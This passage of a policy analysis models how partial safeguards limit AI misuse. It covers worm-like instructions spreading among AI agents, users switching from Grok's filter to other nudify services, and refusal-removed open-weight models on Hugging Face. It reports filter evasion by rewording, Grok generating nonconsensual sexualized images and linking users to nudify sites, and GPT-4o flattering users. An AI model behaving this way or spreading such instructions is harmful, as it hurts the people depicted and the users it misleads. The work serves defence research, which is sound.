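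Only isolation stopped the spread. It confines an agent's tools to a sealed environment and discards any changes made there when the session ends, so the instruction cannot be stored permanently. The rates of storage, execution and transmission fell to zero with every model.

### How many agents need isolation

The AgentWorm study does not calculate a critical coverage, but its growth condition makes this possible. Suppose a random share c of agents have isolation and can neither catch the instruction nor pass it on. Each infected agent then has only k(1 − c) contacts that it could infect, and the infection declines if

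k × s × (1 − c) < γ/(1 − γ)

The table gives the solution for five contacts per cycle. Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates, and the coverage figures are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Success rate | Coverage needed if 5% cleaned per cycle | If 20% cleaned | If 50% cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 99% | 94% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 99% | 94% | 74% |
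| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 98% | 91% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 97% | 88% | 50% |

Slow clean-up requires such high coverage because each agent stays infected for about 20 cycles and makes new contacts in each. R0 is therefore between 38 and 80, compared with 2 to 4.2 when operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle. The speed of clean-up affects the result more than the choice of model does.

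Isolating half the agents would still help. With 5% cleaned per cycle, the infected share would fall from at least 95% to between 46% and 48%. Nearly all the benefit would go to the isolated agents, since more than 90% of the others would still be infected.

Written instructions alone fail in both the slow and the fast case, even if every agent has them. With a 37% attack success rate and five contacts per cycle, each infected agent causes an average of 1.85 new infections per cycle, which is above the limits of 0.053 for the slow case and 1 for the fast case. Operators would have to clean more than 65% of infections per cycle to keep the total from growing.

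Adding the instructions to isolation helps more when clean-up is fast. For the four models together, universal instructions lower the required isolation from 69% to 46% if half of infections are cleaned up per cycle, but only from 98% to 97% if 5% are.

### Default settings as a way to raise coverage

OpenClaw already includes isolation, but users have to turn it on. Zhang and colleagues examined publicly posted configuration files, of which 36 were backups of settings that someone had used and 14 came from active deployments. None of these 50 had isolation enabled. If they were a random sample, the true share could hardly be above 7%, well below the lowest figure in the table. But people who publish their settings may not be typical, and companies with stricter security probably keep theirs private.

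Of the 36 backups, 29 required a password or similar check before anyone could connect to the agent, but such a check does not stop an instruction that arrives through a channel the agent already uses.

Zhang and colleagues recommend turning isolation on by default so that coverage doesn't depend on users finding the setting. Coverage would instead depend on how many users turn isolation off. By the calculation, 24% to 50% of users could turn it off if operators clean half of infections per cycle, but only 1% to 3% could if operators clean 5%.

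The looser limit seems achievable, but the tighter one is doubtful. Isolation also blocks lasting changes that owners want their agents to make, and users abandon inconvenient safeguards. One OpenClaw user weakened a different safeguard, which required approving commands, because the approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day. The users who opt out may also run the busiest and best-connected agents, which would raise the required coverage further. A new default would not protect existing installations unless an update also changed their settings.

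### How far to trust the calculation

The coverage figures assume that every agent is equally likely to message any other, but in practice agents probably communicate mostly within one company or project. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested teams of six agents, and when the infected agent could message only one teammate, the idea usually did not spread past that teammate. Limited connections like these could contain an outbreak at lower coverage than the table suggests, though a close-knit group of unprotected agents could sustain one at higher coverage.

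Success rates are also likely to be lower outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues expect this because real channels carry many unrelated messages, which make the harmful one less prominent. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. When they built a local copy of such a network, the methods that had worked in direct conversation failed there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and reposts diluted the idea.

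If real success rates were a tenth of those in the AgentWorm tests, cleaning half of infections per cycle would end the attack without isolating any agents. If only 5% were cleaned per cycle, suppressing the attack would still require isolating 74% to 87% of agents. The conclusion about slow clean-up is therefore fairly robust, but the one about fast clean-up is not. Attackers could also achieve higher success rates than the researchers, who used fixed message templates and did not tailor them to each model.

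The calculation treats all agents as identical. This matters little if agents with different models mix at random and differ only in how easily the instruction infects them, because the threshold then depends on the attack's average success rate. With equal shares of the five models, the threshold would be 98% coverage if clean-up is slow and 68% if it is fast. But if agents mainly contact others with the same model, whether the attack persists depends on the most susceptible group.

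Wu, Ying and colleagues give a general formula for mixed populations. The two-group formula used earlier for enthusiasts and casual users is a simple case of it. They also warn against reading R0 directly from single-step tests. In their tests, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases where they had to continue harmful work that another agent had apparently begun. An agent's record on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how easily it would join an outbreak.

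Agents that run a fully resistant model count toward coverage just as isolated agents do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread the instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. A population that runs a mix of models might therefore get part of its coverage without isolating any agents. But developers often choose the same models. Of the 15 trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 relied on the GPT-4 family, so an attack that works on one would probably work on most.

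Finally, the projection leaves out people who notice an outbreak and respond to it. Their response would raise the clean-up rate as the attack became more visible, and the framework's developers could release an update that protects many agents at once. Whether these responses would come in time depends on how long a cycle lasts. With Minimax-M2.5, the infection comes close to its long-run level in seven or eight cycles, which is about a week if agents contact five others a day, but only a working day if they contact five an hour. An update would also be less effective against a worm like the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which breaks into machines directly and devises a new attack for each one, so fixing a single flaw does not stop it.

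## Filters, access limits and closures when users can switch

A person refused by one chatbot can try another, whereas an AI agent that resists a harmful message does not go looking for more. This ability to switch is the main limit on partial coverage for hosted services, which run on a provider's computers and which people reach through a website or an app. Because of displacement, the movement of blocked activity to another service, site or tool, a safeguard can look successful to its provider while the misuse continues elsewhere.

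### A model of switching

Suppose 100 people want to make fake nudes. A share c of them first go to a service with a working safeguard. The rest go to an open service, one that does what they ask, and succeed. Of the people the safeguard blocks, a share g give up and the others switch to an open service. The number who succeed is

100(1 − c) + 100c(1 − g) = 100(1 − cg)

If there would be 100 cases of misuse without safeguards, and 40% of blocked users give up while the rest switch to an open service, each ten points of coverage prevent four cases. Misuse falls in a straight line toward 60 cases as coverage nears 100%. When the last open service closes, the remaining users can no longer switch, and misuse drops to zero.

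| Coverage | Nobody gives up | 40% give up | Everybody gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 64 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Last open service closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the drop is 100(1 − g), which is zero if everyone gives up at the first refusal and the full 100 if nobody does. Unlike the SIR model, this model can therefore produce a sudden drop, but it occurs at full coverage and does not depend on R0. Below full coverage, each added point of coverage reduces misuse by the same amount, because stopping one person does not stop another. If an imperfect safeguard stops only a fraction E of the people who meet it, c becomes cE in the formula, and closing the last open service no longer brings misuse to zero.

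The jump also depends on switchers knowing where to go. Suppose instead that they try services at random, meet a guarded one with probability c each time, and give up with probability g after each refusal. Someone who is refused and carries on is back where they started, so the chance s of eventually succeeding satisfies

s = (1 − c) + c(1 − g)s

which gives s = (1 − c)/(1 − c + cg). With g at 40%, coverage of 50% leaves 71 successful misusers, 90% leaves 22 and 99% leaves two. There is no jump at the end, and the last points of coverage are worth far more than the first. A provider that adds a filter when most of its rivals already have one could therefore do a lot of good, provided that the remaining open services are hard to find.

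### How easy the alternatives are to find

People who use nudify tools can easily find alternatives. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 nudify sites, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. On April 1, 2026, 163 of them appeared to be reachable from the United Kingdom, and only two of those checked that users were adults. The search covered only sites that turn up in ordinary search engines, so the true number of sites is higher.

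Just over half of the traffic to the ten largest sites came from direct visits, which usually means the visitor already knew the address. Another quarter came from search engines, and only 3.6% from social media. Blocking links on social networks would therefore inconvenience few existing users, though it might stop some new ones. People who have bookmarked a site don't search at random, so the straight-line version of the model probably describes them better.

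As with apps in the stores, coverage has to be weighted by use. The most popular of the 181 sites had 9 million visitors a month, so closing it would block at most about 22% of the combined audience. If 40% of its visitors gave up, misuse would fall by about 9%.

A hosting company or payment firm may be able to close many sites at once by withdrawing its service, which could be quicker and raise coverage more than dozens of separate complaints. ISD found that the sites depend on highly concentrated hosting and that a smaller number of connected operators run many of them. The operators have already partly prepared for such withdrawals, for example by routing payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries while displaying the logos of ordinary payment companies.

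### The Grok surge

The sexualized images that Grok produced in early 2026 are the nearest thing to a test of the switching model on a large service. Elon Musk's company xAI owns both Grok and X, where Grok has a public account. Users replied to other people's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread.

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images on Grok's account. They found 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, 14 times as many. They estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million,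 were sexualized pictures of women.

That is about 8,300 an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh separately counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour. If each of the five produced 79, Grok produced 94% of the six services' output. If the five together produced 79, Grok's share was 99%.

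Grok's true share of all fake nudes must have been much lower than those numbers suggest, so a safeguard on Grok alone would not have had the nearly complete coverage they imply. Oh counted what Grok posted in public, but nudify tools usually deliver pictures privately, and 40 million people a month visit such sites.

The surge is evidence that small obstacles matter. Nudify sites were available throughout December, many with free trials, yet images on Grok's account multiplied when people saw how easy it was to ask. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists the steps that Grok removed. Previously, an abuser had to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image, and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did all of this. Many people who sent those replies had presumably not cared enough to take the four steps. Some must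 also have been copying what they saw or responding to the publicity, so convenience cannot explain the whole increase.

#### After the limit to paying users

On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues say this significantly reduced the number of images but give no figure. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing by the European non-profit AI Forensics, verified users, who pay for a subscription, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If subscribers kept making images at the same rate and few other people signed up, these shares imply that the total on X fell by roughly 78%.

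That figure is the safeguard's coverage, c, and does not measure g. Grok's separate app still let people generate pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). If every blocked user gave up, total misuse by Grok's users fell to 22% of its earlier level. If 40% gave up, it fell to 69%, and if nobody did, it did not fall. The drop on X would have been 78% in all three cases.

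The content of the images changed as well. AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1, and 53% showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. If this drop and the estimated 78% fall in volume hold for the same period, the number of such images on X would have fallen to about 4% of the original.

The second fall seems too large for the subscription rule to explain, since paying to use a tool does not make people ask for more modest pictures. Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, reported on January 14 that Grok had already begun to refuse or tone down requests from subscribers too. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found that Grok sometimes described a scene in words instead of producing the requested picture. xAI had apparently started to tighten the filter before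 it announced any change, so nobody can separate the effects of the access limit and the filter.

#### After the wider block

X announced the filter on January 14, saying it had taken measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that the change applied to subscribers. In a statement quoted by DW, X also promised to block the generation of such pictures, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

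Conger and colleagues found that, despite the filter on X, Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, though it largely ignored requests for bikinis. Rewording a request within the same service is also a form of displacement, and it takes the user a few seconds.

The larger gap was that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app. Nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, and with 29 of 43 between January 27 and 28. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference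 that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request that the reporters tried on them, so coverage was three in four by number of chatbots. The fourth was well known for complying, and good filters on the other three do not provide much protection when users know which service to choose.

It is unclear whether people moved from X to Grok's website. On January 19, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, adds that the researchers could bypass the restrictions on X by going directly to the website. Both findings show that people could switch, but the website was already producing explicit material before the restrictions, and AI Forensics did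 not compare the volume before and after.

Some X users may have looked for other tools. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, by Patane, an analyst at the research company Graphika, describes users who replied to pictures of undressed women by asking Grok which app was best at making them. Grok named nudify services and linked to them. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted a tool or were advertising one.

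A rise in traffic to nudify sites would be better evidence, but it could be hard to detect. The surge produced about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. Even if all of those images had been made on nudify sites instead, each by a separate visitor, the sites would have gained about 6 million visits a month on top of an audience of more than 40 million. If most people gave up and the rest made several images per visit, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation.

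#### What the Delft study adds

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured what remained on X a month later. From February 19 to March 27, 2026, they used ten accounts set up for the purpose to visit Grok's public replies at random times and record the latest conversations. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526.

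That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Even if all 1,436 missing pictures had been intimate images that X or the user had deleted, the share would still be below 6%.

The study clearly shows that the filter let some requests through, with cases appearing throughout the five weeks rather than in a single burst. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping clothes for swimwear, which X had said it would block, while 28.4% involved a particular sexualized costume, such as a bunny or nurse outfit. A case could count in both categories. It is plausible that users got past the filter by changing the wording of their requests, but this is unproven because nobody classified the January images in the same way.

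However, the number of images this share represents depends on how many Grok was posting in total. In March, 3% would be about 15,000 images a day if Grok was posting as many as during the surge, or about 1,000 if it had returned to the level before Musk's post. Neither figure is reliable, because the study counts conversations rather than images and does not estimate Grok's total number of conversations.

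Still, the share makes it very likely that public misuse was well below its peak. For 3% to equal the 200,000 a day of early January, Grok would have had to post more than 6 million images a day, 13 times as many as during the surge. Conger and colleagues counted any sexualized picture of a woman, while the Delft researchers required an explicit request, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

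The 3% also does not measure how often the filter fails, because the image conversations exclude requests that Grok refused without producing a picture. If 1,000 people asked for an intimate image and Grok complied with 30, the percentage would depend mainly on how many harmless images other users made that day.

It is harder to say how much of the decline xAI caused. Social media crazes fade, and there was no comparable unfiltered service to show how fast this one would have faded. The share of revealing images dropped within two weeks, while Grok was visibly refusing requests, which suggests that the filter caused most of the decline on X. Regulators and courts are still dealing with the consequences. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*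 (2026).

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

X's filter made one convenient service less useful, whereas the closure of MrDeepfakes in 2025 removed a whole site. It was one of the best-known places to share and commission fake pornography of real people. On April 28, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. MrDeepfakes shut down a week later, and its operators said an essential service provider had cut it off.

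Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, whose board for adult requests was discussed earlier in connection with the spread of skills. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each site section devoted to fakes, they combined the site's other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had followed the same path before the law passed. They compared the two afterward. If the law or the closure had suppressed the activity, the fakes section should have fallen below the average.

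The test of whether a gap could be due to chance repeats the analysis for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that section. The p-value is the share of all sections, including the fakes section itself, that departed from their averages at least as sharply as the fakes section did.

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap after April 28 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
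| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

None of the sections clearly declined, and five of the seven measures rose more sharply than any comparison section. The value of 0.10 for 4chan is the lowest possible with only ten sections to compare. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86.1% asked for AI-made or edited sexual images of real people.

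Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. Their data firmly support the finding that the events did not suppress activity, but displacement from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the growth elsewhere. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or well under 200 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. It also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes.

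The timing supports the same conclusion. Activity on Website A began to pull ahead in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The cause might have been anticipation of the law, British online safety rules that took effect at about that time, or the spread of better image generators. A comparison with ordinary pornography does not control for better generators, because they would increase the number of fakes without affecting the other sections. An 11-day outage in April further complicates the comparison on 4chan.

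The switching model would have predicted only a small drop in misuse anyway. MrDeepfakes had about 8% of the combined total of contributors to that site and the two unnamed ones, so if 40% of its users gave up when it closed, misuse would have fallen by about 3%. A closure can only increase activity on the sites that remain, so a study of those sites cannot measure how many people gave up.

The result for the law, which could have reduced activity everywhere, is more discouraging. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that takedowns were happening on any of the three sites, and the Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The study therefore tests whether a warning deters people, not whether removals do. Interviews with the contributors might have helped explain why the warning failed. The closest substitute is *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues,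 2026), which found that many posters on 4chan and Reddit knew about the laws but weren't concerned about them.

Past closures and bans have had mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research finding that after two large sex-advertising sites closed in 2018 under another US law, advertisements on offshore sites increased within months. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite studies in which bans reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed them. These findings are compatible, since a platform can improve while its former users continue elsewhere.

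### Account bans

During the Grok surge, xAI said that it permanently suspended accounts for illegal content and that anyone who made such content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Delft data show how much such a policy could achieve.

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. Nine users accounted for 20.3% of the cases, or about 34 each, and the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56.2%. Banning each user after their first case could have prevented at most the 687 later cases, or 45%. The limit is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's activity, and some who appeared once had surely made other requests.

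Banned users can also return. If 40% of them gave up for good and the rest immediately opened new accounts, bans after the first offense would have prevented about 18% of the sampled cases. The most active users are probably the least likely to give up. Limiting access to paying users, as X did, may help even though it lets subscribers continue, because each new account then costs money and payment records make returning users easier to recognize.

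A ban works only if the provider notices the offense and acts on it. Fontana and colleagues mention a 2024 audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed similar images after copyright complaints. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases in the spring of 2026, which suggests that X was still slow to close such accounts, although the study did not check which of them stayed open.

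A ban can be worthwhile even if every abuser moves to another service. An abuser who has to move from X to a private website can still make the picture, but can no longer post it with one reply under the victim's own photograph. The victim might be humiliated much less, even though the number of images would stay the same.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first offers a new model to a small group and widens access later. In the switching model, this is the only case where a single provider can start above the critical level of coverage. If no other service can do what the new model does, people without access have no alternative to switch to. They cannot misuse the new ability, however determined they are, unless someone with access shares it or the model leaks.

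The protection ends when a comparable open service appears. If coverage is 90% and 40% of blocked users give up, misuse would jump that day from zero to 64% of its unrestricted level, even though the first developer had changed nothing. A staged release therefore gives defenders as much time as the developer's lead over the least careful competitor, which they can use, for example, to fix software flaws that the model can find.

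Nudify tools had passed this point long before the Grok surge. Limiting access to one more image generator could make abuse less convenient but could not keep the ability scarce. Staged release is therefore much less useful against image abuse than against misuse of an ability that only one or two companies have.

X's limit to subscribers was a weaker access limit because it selected people by their willingness to pay and did not check what they wanted the tool for. AI Forensics objected that X had monetized the restriction and left the capability in place. The objection is fair for paying users, but it leaves out the unknown number of free users who may have stopped.

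### Effort and persistence

People who see friction as useful and people who call guardrails useless against determined abusers can both be right, because they have different users in mind. Suppose 70 of 100 would-be misusers are casual, and 90% of them give up when a service refuses. The other 30 are determined, and only 10% of them give up. If every popular service has a filter but an open one remains, seven casual and 27 determined users succeed, so the filters reduce the number of misusers by 66%.

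However, if each determined user makes five times as many images as a casual one, the number of images falls by only 35%. The filter therefore looks effective when measured by the number of offenders, but much less so when measured by the number of images. It helps victims of bored classmates far more often than victims of skilled, obsessive abusers.

A 2025 example safety case by Joshua Clymer and co-authors treats misusers' persistence as a matter of degree. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, a hypothetical developer pays testers to attack its safeguards and records how much effort a successful evasion takes. A quantitative model then uses that effort to estimate how many misusers would persist and how much harm they would do. The argument has no critical level of protection, because each increase in the time evasion takes leads more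 people to give up and lowers expected harm a little.

Switching limits how much safeguards can reduce misuse, because a misuser needs only the easiest route. Suppose every ten hours of required effort halves the number of people who persist. The table shows how many of 100 would-be misusers remain when there is no other service, and when they can find and learn to use an open one in ten hours.

| Hours needed to evade the safeguard | No alternative | Alternative that takes ten hours |
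|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 71 | 71 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 40 | 6 | 50 |

Until evading a safeguard takes ten hours, strengthening it reduces misuse gradually, whether or not users have an alternative. Beyond that point, strengthening it further doesn't reduce misuse, because everyone still trying switches to the alternative. A developer that measures only the effort of evading its own filter would wrongly claim that misuse had fallen from 50 to six.

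A modest filter is enough when misusers have an easy alternative that works equally well. If that alternative takes ten hours, there is no reason to spend heavily on a safeguard that takes 40 hours to evade. Making the alternative harder to find or use would prevent more misuse. If it took 20 hours instead of ten, the number of persistent misusers would fall from 50 to 25, provided that evading the original safeguard also took at least 20 hours.

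In January, people could still make the Grok images by opening a different website, which took perhaps a minute. That extra step may well have stopped many people who were only joining in a craze under someone else's photograph, but it would hardly have delayed anyone with a particular victim in mind.

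## Safeguards on open-weight models

When xAI tightened Grok's filter in January 2026, the change applied to everyone on X at once, because the model ran only on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up this control. People who have downloaded the weights can keep the old version, remove its safeguards and share the result. Misusers whom hosted services turn away can then use such a copy instead, and no provider can shut it down.

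### What coverage means after release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Withdrawing the official files would make the model harder to get, but nobody could reliably stop existing copies from circulating.

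Software patches and safer versions of open-weight models both depend on people installing them, and many people install patches late or never. But a patch protects the computer it is installed on, so owners have a reason to install it, and a worm like Code Red has fewer targets as more of them do so. A safer version of a model mainly protects other people from the user, so someone who intends to misuse the model has no reason to switch. Suppose a million people use a model, 1,000 of them for fraud. If 95% of all users switch to a corrected version but the fraudsters all keep the old one, the correction stops no fraud.

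Counting the copies that have safeguards is as misleading a measure of coverage as counting users. If 999 of 1,000 downloadable copies have their safeguards intact, everyone who wants the altered one can still download it. In the SIR model of epidemics, protecting most of the population is enough because each infected person contacts a limited number of people before the infection ends. Any number of people can download a file from a public website. How well the safeguards work therefore depends on whether any usable altered copy remains, and on how much effort it takes to find and run.

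### How many refusal-removed models there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, surveys the supply of refusal-removed models, which are altered copies that no longer decline harmful requests. The firm searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, using 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese. It also collected everything 15 prolific producers had published there. An AI model then sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates, which dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

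The search found 3,471 originals, in which someone had removed a model's refusals, and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 per original. Repackaging compresses a model so that it runs on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. These figures count entries on the site, so there may be fewer distinct models. No human checked the sorting, and the search missed private collections and other hosts.

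Production rose sharply after November 2025, when a new tool removed most of the need for technical knowledge. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people who had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month not linked to it, well above the earlier average. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since 21% of all originals contain no indication of how they were made.

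There were 8,164 acts of copying among 11,635 entries (originals and copies together), or 0.7 copies per entry. This ratio corresponds to a reproduction number; the 2.4 copies per original does not. Because the ratio is below 1, copying alone would die out. New originals keep the supply going, much as an outside source sustains a misuse whose R is below 1. Stopping all repackaging would still leave hundreds of new originals a month, although they would be harder to run.

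Lin, Li and colleagues had already counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). They started from 1,218 known examples and traced which other models shared their ancestry or training data. In tests, 84 of the models they found answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. Their total is close to the one from 10a Labs, but growth may have continued, because this count goes back to 2022 and includes models that never had refusal training.

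Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 models, or 16.5%, as not suitable for all audiences. The flag is a label on the model's page, and the flagged models were still on the site when the researchers looked. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models on at least one of five other hosting sites, some of which automatically mirror Hugging Face.

### The arithmetic of takedowns

Suppose a refusal-removed model has n copies, and hosts remove each one with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that they remove all of them is r^n, so the model stays available with probability

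1 − r^n

| Copies | Each removed with probability 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 80 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 55% |

If takedowns remove 90% of copies at random, a model with one copy has a 10% chance of surviving, and a model with four copies has about a 34% chance. Four is close to typical, since an original and its repackaged copies total 3.4 on average. Popular models have more copies, so takedowns are least likely to eliminate the models that people want most. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

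The last row describes a user who would accept any of 20 similar models, each with four copies. Hosts would have to remove 99.87% of the copies to reduce that user's chance of finding one to 10%. As with closing hosted services, nearly all of the effect on availability comes from removing the last few copies, and there is no lower threshold like 1 − 1/R0 at which coverage would be enough.

The formula can be too pessimistic. If one host searches its whole site for every version of a banned model, the four copies tend to disappear or survive together, and the chance that at least one remains falls from 34% toward 10%. A casual user may also have trouble finding a copy that is still online.

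But the formula also treats each removal as permanent, whereas anyone with a private copy can upload it again. If a copy stays up for one day on average and returns nine days after each removal, it is online 10% of the time. With four such copies, at least one is online 34% of the time, and a user needs only one download.

### Going after the largest suppliers

Takedowns can eliminate more copies by targeting the largest repackagers, just as protection can be more effective when it targets the hubs of a network. Removing three repackagers at random, out of more than a thousand, would eliminate about 24 copies, while removing the three largest would eliminate about 4,200. Targeting the largest three would leave about 2.1 entries per model instead of 3.4. If hosts then removed 90% of what was left, an average model would have about a 20% chance of surviving instead of 30%.

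One of the three largest accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since the data collection, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs report that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but do not say how many of the 936 had no other copy, which would have shown how much a targeted removal achieves.

A repackager is probably easy to replace, because the originals are public and the work is largely automated. The biggest repackager takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far, so others can see what is in demand. Banning a repackager may also remove a lot of harmless material. Another of the three hosts more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them have had refusals removed, so a host would do better to remove those models than to close the account.

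Registries, which let a developer install a model with one command, may be a better target. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models with their refusals removed. It judged a quarter of these explicitly malicious, while the rest could have legitimate uses. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentions the same registry, while 14% mentions downloading directly from Hugging Face. One model family powers 30% of the applications, mainly because that registry offers it by default.

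The timing also suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, as the registry matured and months before the easier tool multiplied the supply of originals. If the registry dropped the model family from its catalog, people could still misuse it, because existing applications could keep their copies and new ones could get it elsewhere. But fewer people might bother, and that could reduce misuse more than deleting a thousand obscure models would.

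### The Civitai ban

Civitai is the leading site for sharing models that generate sexual images. Many of its models are small add-ons that let a general image generator depict a particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women.

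In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Users then organized to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face's rules also prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

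If Civitai had around 35,000 such models, about one in seven moved, so the ban may have made most of the catalog harder to find. But users presumably moved the most popular models first, and those 5,000 could account for most of the earlier downloads. Comparing downloads on both sites before and after the ban would show whether it reduced them overall, but neither study includes this comparison.

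A slightly earlier change to Civitai's rules also led to models being moved to another site. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight sites. The models' creators had advertised them for purposes that major hosts prohibit or restrict, most often sexual images. Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Almost half of the study's models from April date from that day.

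Civitai received 451 uploads of such models in April and 446 in May, so the April rules did not noticeably reduce the supply. These figures don't measure whether the May ban worked, because only about 4% of the models in the study depict real people.

The archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, and these made up 12% of the harmful models on the archive. The share of removed models that remained available there could be much higher or lower than 12%, because the study does not report how many models Civitai removed in total.

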